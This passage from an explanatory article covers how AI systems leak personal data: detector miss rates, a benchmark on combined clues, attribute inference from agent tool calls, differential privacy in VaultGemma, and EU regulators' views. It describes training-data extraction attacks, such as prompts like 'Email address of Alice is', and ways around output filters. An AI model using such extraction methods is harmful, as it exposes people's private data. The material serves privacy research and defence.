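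The same problem limits combinations of different detectors. If two detectors each miss 10% of items, together they miss 1% only if their misses are independent. If the second also misses 80% of what the first missed, together they miss 8%, and that small improvement may not justify the extra false alarms. Developers can measure how much a second detector helps by running both on the same labelled text and counting the items both miss.

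Misses can also cluster on the same people. Suppose a chatbot mentions each of 1,000 customers 100 times, and the detector misses 2% of the 100,000 mentions. If the misses are random, about 870 customers' names get through at least once. If the detector always misses the same 20 names, only those 20 customers are exposed, but in every mention. Recall is 98% in both cases. Real detectors probably fall in between, since Pham and colleagues found that detectors miss names resembling minerals or places far more often than common names.

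### Details that reveal something only together

A filter that caught every name and number would still not make a text anonymous. De Bourcy and colleagues describe OpenAI's Privacy Filter as "not an anonymization, compliance, or a safety guarantee", and they count "treating unredacted output as safe for release" as misuse.

Details that are harmless on their own can together reveal a private fact. *QuasiLeak-Bench* (2026) tests whether detectors can detect such combinations. In one example, a guest asks an accommodation provider for a fridge that stays cold, a juice box by the bed and food with the grams of carbohydrate listed. Together, these requests suggest that the guest has diabetes.

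The benchmark has 5,000 synthetic messages in English. Each comes with a profile of the sender, covering eight attributes such as age, income and health, and a policy on which attributes to hide from the recipient. For example, a guest with diabetes might want to hide the condition from an accommodation provider but not from a clinic.

One language model proposed the clues, and another tried to guess the attribute from them. The researchers scored the guesser's confidence from 0 for chance to 1 for certainty. Each clue had to score below 0.45 by itself, and a group of two to four clues had to score at least 0.50. A group can therefore pass while revealing only slightly more than its strongest clue. A model then wrote a message around the clues.

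The benchmark's main score is a strict form of F1. For full credit, a detector must return every clue in a group, name the attribute the clues reveal, and not flag facts the sender is willing to share.

| Detector | Score |
|---|---|
| Presidio, GLiNER2-PII and Privacy Filter | 0 |
| Best existing detector for indirect disclosures | 0.062 |
| Gemma 4 12B, the best model that fits on a consumer graphics card | 0.242 |
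| Claude Opus 5 | 0.679 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.718 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.754 |

Presidio found 0.9% of the clues to facts that the sender wanted to hide, GLiNER2-PII found 0.2% and Privacy Filter found 0.1%. Running all three would find at most 1.2%. The rates are low partly because none of the detectors has a category for clues such as a request for a cold fridge. The benchmark also assumes that another detector has already removed explicit identifiers, which left little for these three to find.

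Human review is not an easy solution. Four of the researchers checked 200 messages and scored 0.230 without help. With suggestions from Claude Opus 5 they scored 0.537, below the 0.601 that Claude scored alone. They rarely found groups that Claude had missed, and they seem to have rejected some of its correct findings.

Training helped much more. A model with 4 billion parameters, trained on 3,500 of the messages, scored 0.798 on 1,000 others, compared with 0.756 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the same process generated the training and test messages, so the model may have partly learned what planted clues look like. An output filter would also rarely have a profile of the person or a policy on what to hide.

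The benchmark does not show how common such groups are in ordinary text. The researchers searched 700 real documents and found 104 candidates, of which only 20 passed the quality check without further review.

### What an agent's requests reveal

Agents also disclose personal details in the requests they send to other programs. In *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside services. They created 1,000 synthetic users with 17 attributes each. For every user, an agent carried out one task in each of travel, health, shopping and career learning. The agents made 67,950 calls to real tools in total. A language model then had to guess every attribute from the records of these calls, without seeing the conversations.

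| What the guesser could see | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 17.97% |
| Calls to one server | 24.24% |
| All calls in one task | 26.25% |
| All calls in the user's four tasks | 32.77% |

Four of the 17 attributes are exact identifiers: name, phone number, email address and government ID number. With the calls from one task, the guesser got only 35 of 16,000 identifiers right, 34 of them names. For the other 13 attributes, the share of correct guesses rose from at most 23.5% to 34.3%.

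The study shows that records with almost no names or numbers to mask can still reveal something about a user's religion or citizenship. It is not evidence that agents protect identifiers, because the researchers kept identifiers out of the tasks.

Most of this information came from what the agents sent. Guesses based only on the names of the tools and the order of the calls were correct 14.53% of the time, which is worse than guessing without any records. Adding the content of the agents' requests raised the figure to 27.71%. A filter could remove some of this content, but an agent planning a trip cannot find a step-free route without asking for one, and that request may suggest a disability.

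The increase from one task to four is a problem for any filter that checks one message at a time, because each message may be harmless while the messages together form a profile. Duan and colleagues suggest keeping sessions with different services separate, but they did not test whether this helps. Their users were synthetic, so real requests may reveal more or less.

### Protection during training

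Developers can also reduce the risk before the model is in use. They can clean the training data with a detector and remove duplicate passages, which models are more likely to memorize. Ippolito and colleagues point out that a model may still memorize a passage that appears only once.

Differential privacy does provide a guarantee. It compares two training sets, D and D′, that differ in one record. A training method M with some randomness in it is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

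Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A result can be the model itself or anything the model outputs, such as an answer containing a particular phone number. ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can multiply the probability of a result, and δ (delta) is a very small amount by which the probability can exceed that limit.

With ε = 2, the factor is e², or about 7.4. If a model trained without a certain web page would give Dana Whitlock's phone number once in a million attempts, a model trained with that page would give it at most about 7.4 times in a million. With ε = 10, the limit is about 22,000 times in a million. The guarantee does not stop the model from guessing a predictable email address.

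To train a model this way, developers limit how much each record can change the model at each training step and then add random noise. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a Google model with 1 billion parameters, at the time the largest open model trained this way from scratch. Its ε is at most 2 and its δ is at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

A record here is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person. In the model's announcement, also titled *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the model essentially does not learn a fact that appears in only one sequence, but can generally provide one that appears in many. The limit weakens quickly with repetition, because ε grows in proportion to the number of sequences that contain the fact. The factor is e⁶, or about 400, for a phone number in three sequences, and about 1.2 million for one in seven, which is practically no protection. Google's training mixture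 could include the same document up to seven times.

This helps explain two test results that seem to conflict. Google gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training samples, and it never reproduced the next 50, even approximately. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi used 14,460 passages that appear at least five times in the Pile. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, which Google trained without differential privacy. Most of Google's samples probably appeared only once or a few times, and the guarantee is strongest for such text.

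Diwan and colleagues also tested VaultGemma with 200 prompts such as "Email address of Alice is". Two answers contained details that matched real people, one of whom works at Westminster City Council. The researchers could not check whether these details were in the training data, so the model may have guessed some of them.

Differential privacy also makes the model less accurate. VaultGemma scored 11% on the general knowledge test TriviaQA, compared with 40% for Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size trained without differential privacy. Part of the gap probably comes from Gemma 3's newer training methods. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compared the factual accuracy of texts the two models wrote. On science topics, VaultGemma averaged 39.5% and Gemma 3 1B 50.4%. If such errors extend to statements about people, a model that reveals less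 personal data may also make more false statements about them.

A company can apply differential privacy only when it fine-tunes a model on its own records. This protects those records, but not personal data that the model memorized earlier.

### What filters cover that training cannot

Data cleaning and differential privacy protect only the training data. An output filter also covers personal data from prompts, web pages and files, as well as made-up numbers in the model's output.

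A filter is also much quicker to change than a model. When someone asks a company to stop its chatbot from giving out their address, a developer can add the address to a block list within minutes. Retraining a large model takes far longer, and Borkar and colleagues found that removing some people's data can expose other people's. A new filter rule leaves the model unchanged, so it cannot have this effect.

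Personal data remains in the model even when a filter blocks it from the output. Anyone with a copy of the model can run it without the filter, so an output filter offers little protection for models that the public can download. If a filter uses a list of names to block, that list is itself a collection of personal data, and blocked answers can reveal who is on it, as happened with the names ChatGPT could not write.

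### What regulators expect

European regulators treat the model and the filter around it separately. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data directly from the model, and of obtaining it through queries, is "insignificant" for every person in the training data. The test covers both deliberate and accidental access, and takes into account all the means people are reasonably likely to use.

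The board does not say what probability would be insignificant. But because its standard applies to every person, a low average miss rate is not enough if the misses cluster on a few people. Passing a test against known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks.

A filter can make it harder to obtain personal data through queries, but the EDPB says regulators should also consider direct access to the model. A filter alone is therefore unlikely to make a model anonymous. It can still help a company justify using the model. Companies often rely on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that requires them to weigh their own interests against those of the people affected. The EDPB lists output filters among the measures that can reduce the impact on those people.

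France's data protection authority, the CNIL, applies a similar test to the whole system around a model. Under its *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), the use of a system can in some cases fall outside the GDPR even if the underlying model is not anonymous. For this, users must be unable to access or copy the model, and the likelihood of extracting personal data through the system must be insignificant. The company building the system must always test it with attacks, and its documentation may need to cover known ways around output filters.

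This exemption concerns personal data stored in the model. The EDPB considers that the GDPR still applies to personal data that a company collects while people use the system, even if the model is anonymous. A shop whose chatbot processes customers' names and addresses would therefore have to comply.

The CNIL also accepts filters for responding to individuals' requests when retraining would be disproportionate. According to PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR*, the CNIL prefers general rules against generating personal data over simple blacklists. A general rule avoids keeping a list of names, but it relies on a detector, which will miss some personal data.

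The CNIL recommends that companies repeat their analysis regularly, because new attacks may succeed where older ones failed. If someone extracts personal data, the company must determine whether this is a data breach and, if it is likely to put people at risk, notify the CNIL within 72 hours. In serious cases, the CNIL can require the company to retrain the model or withdraw it.
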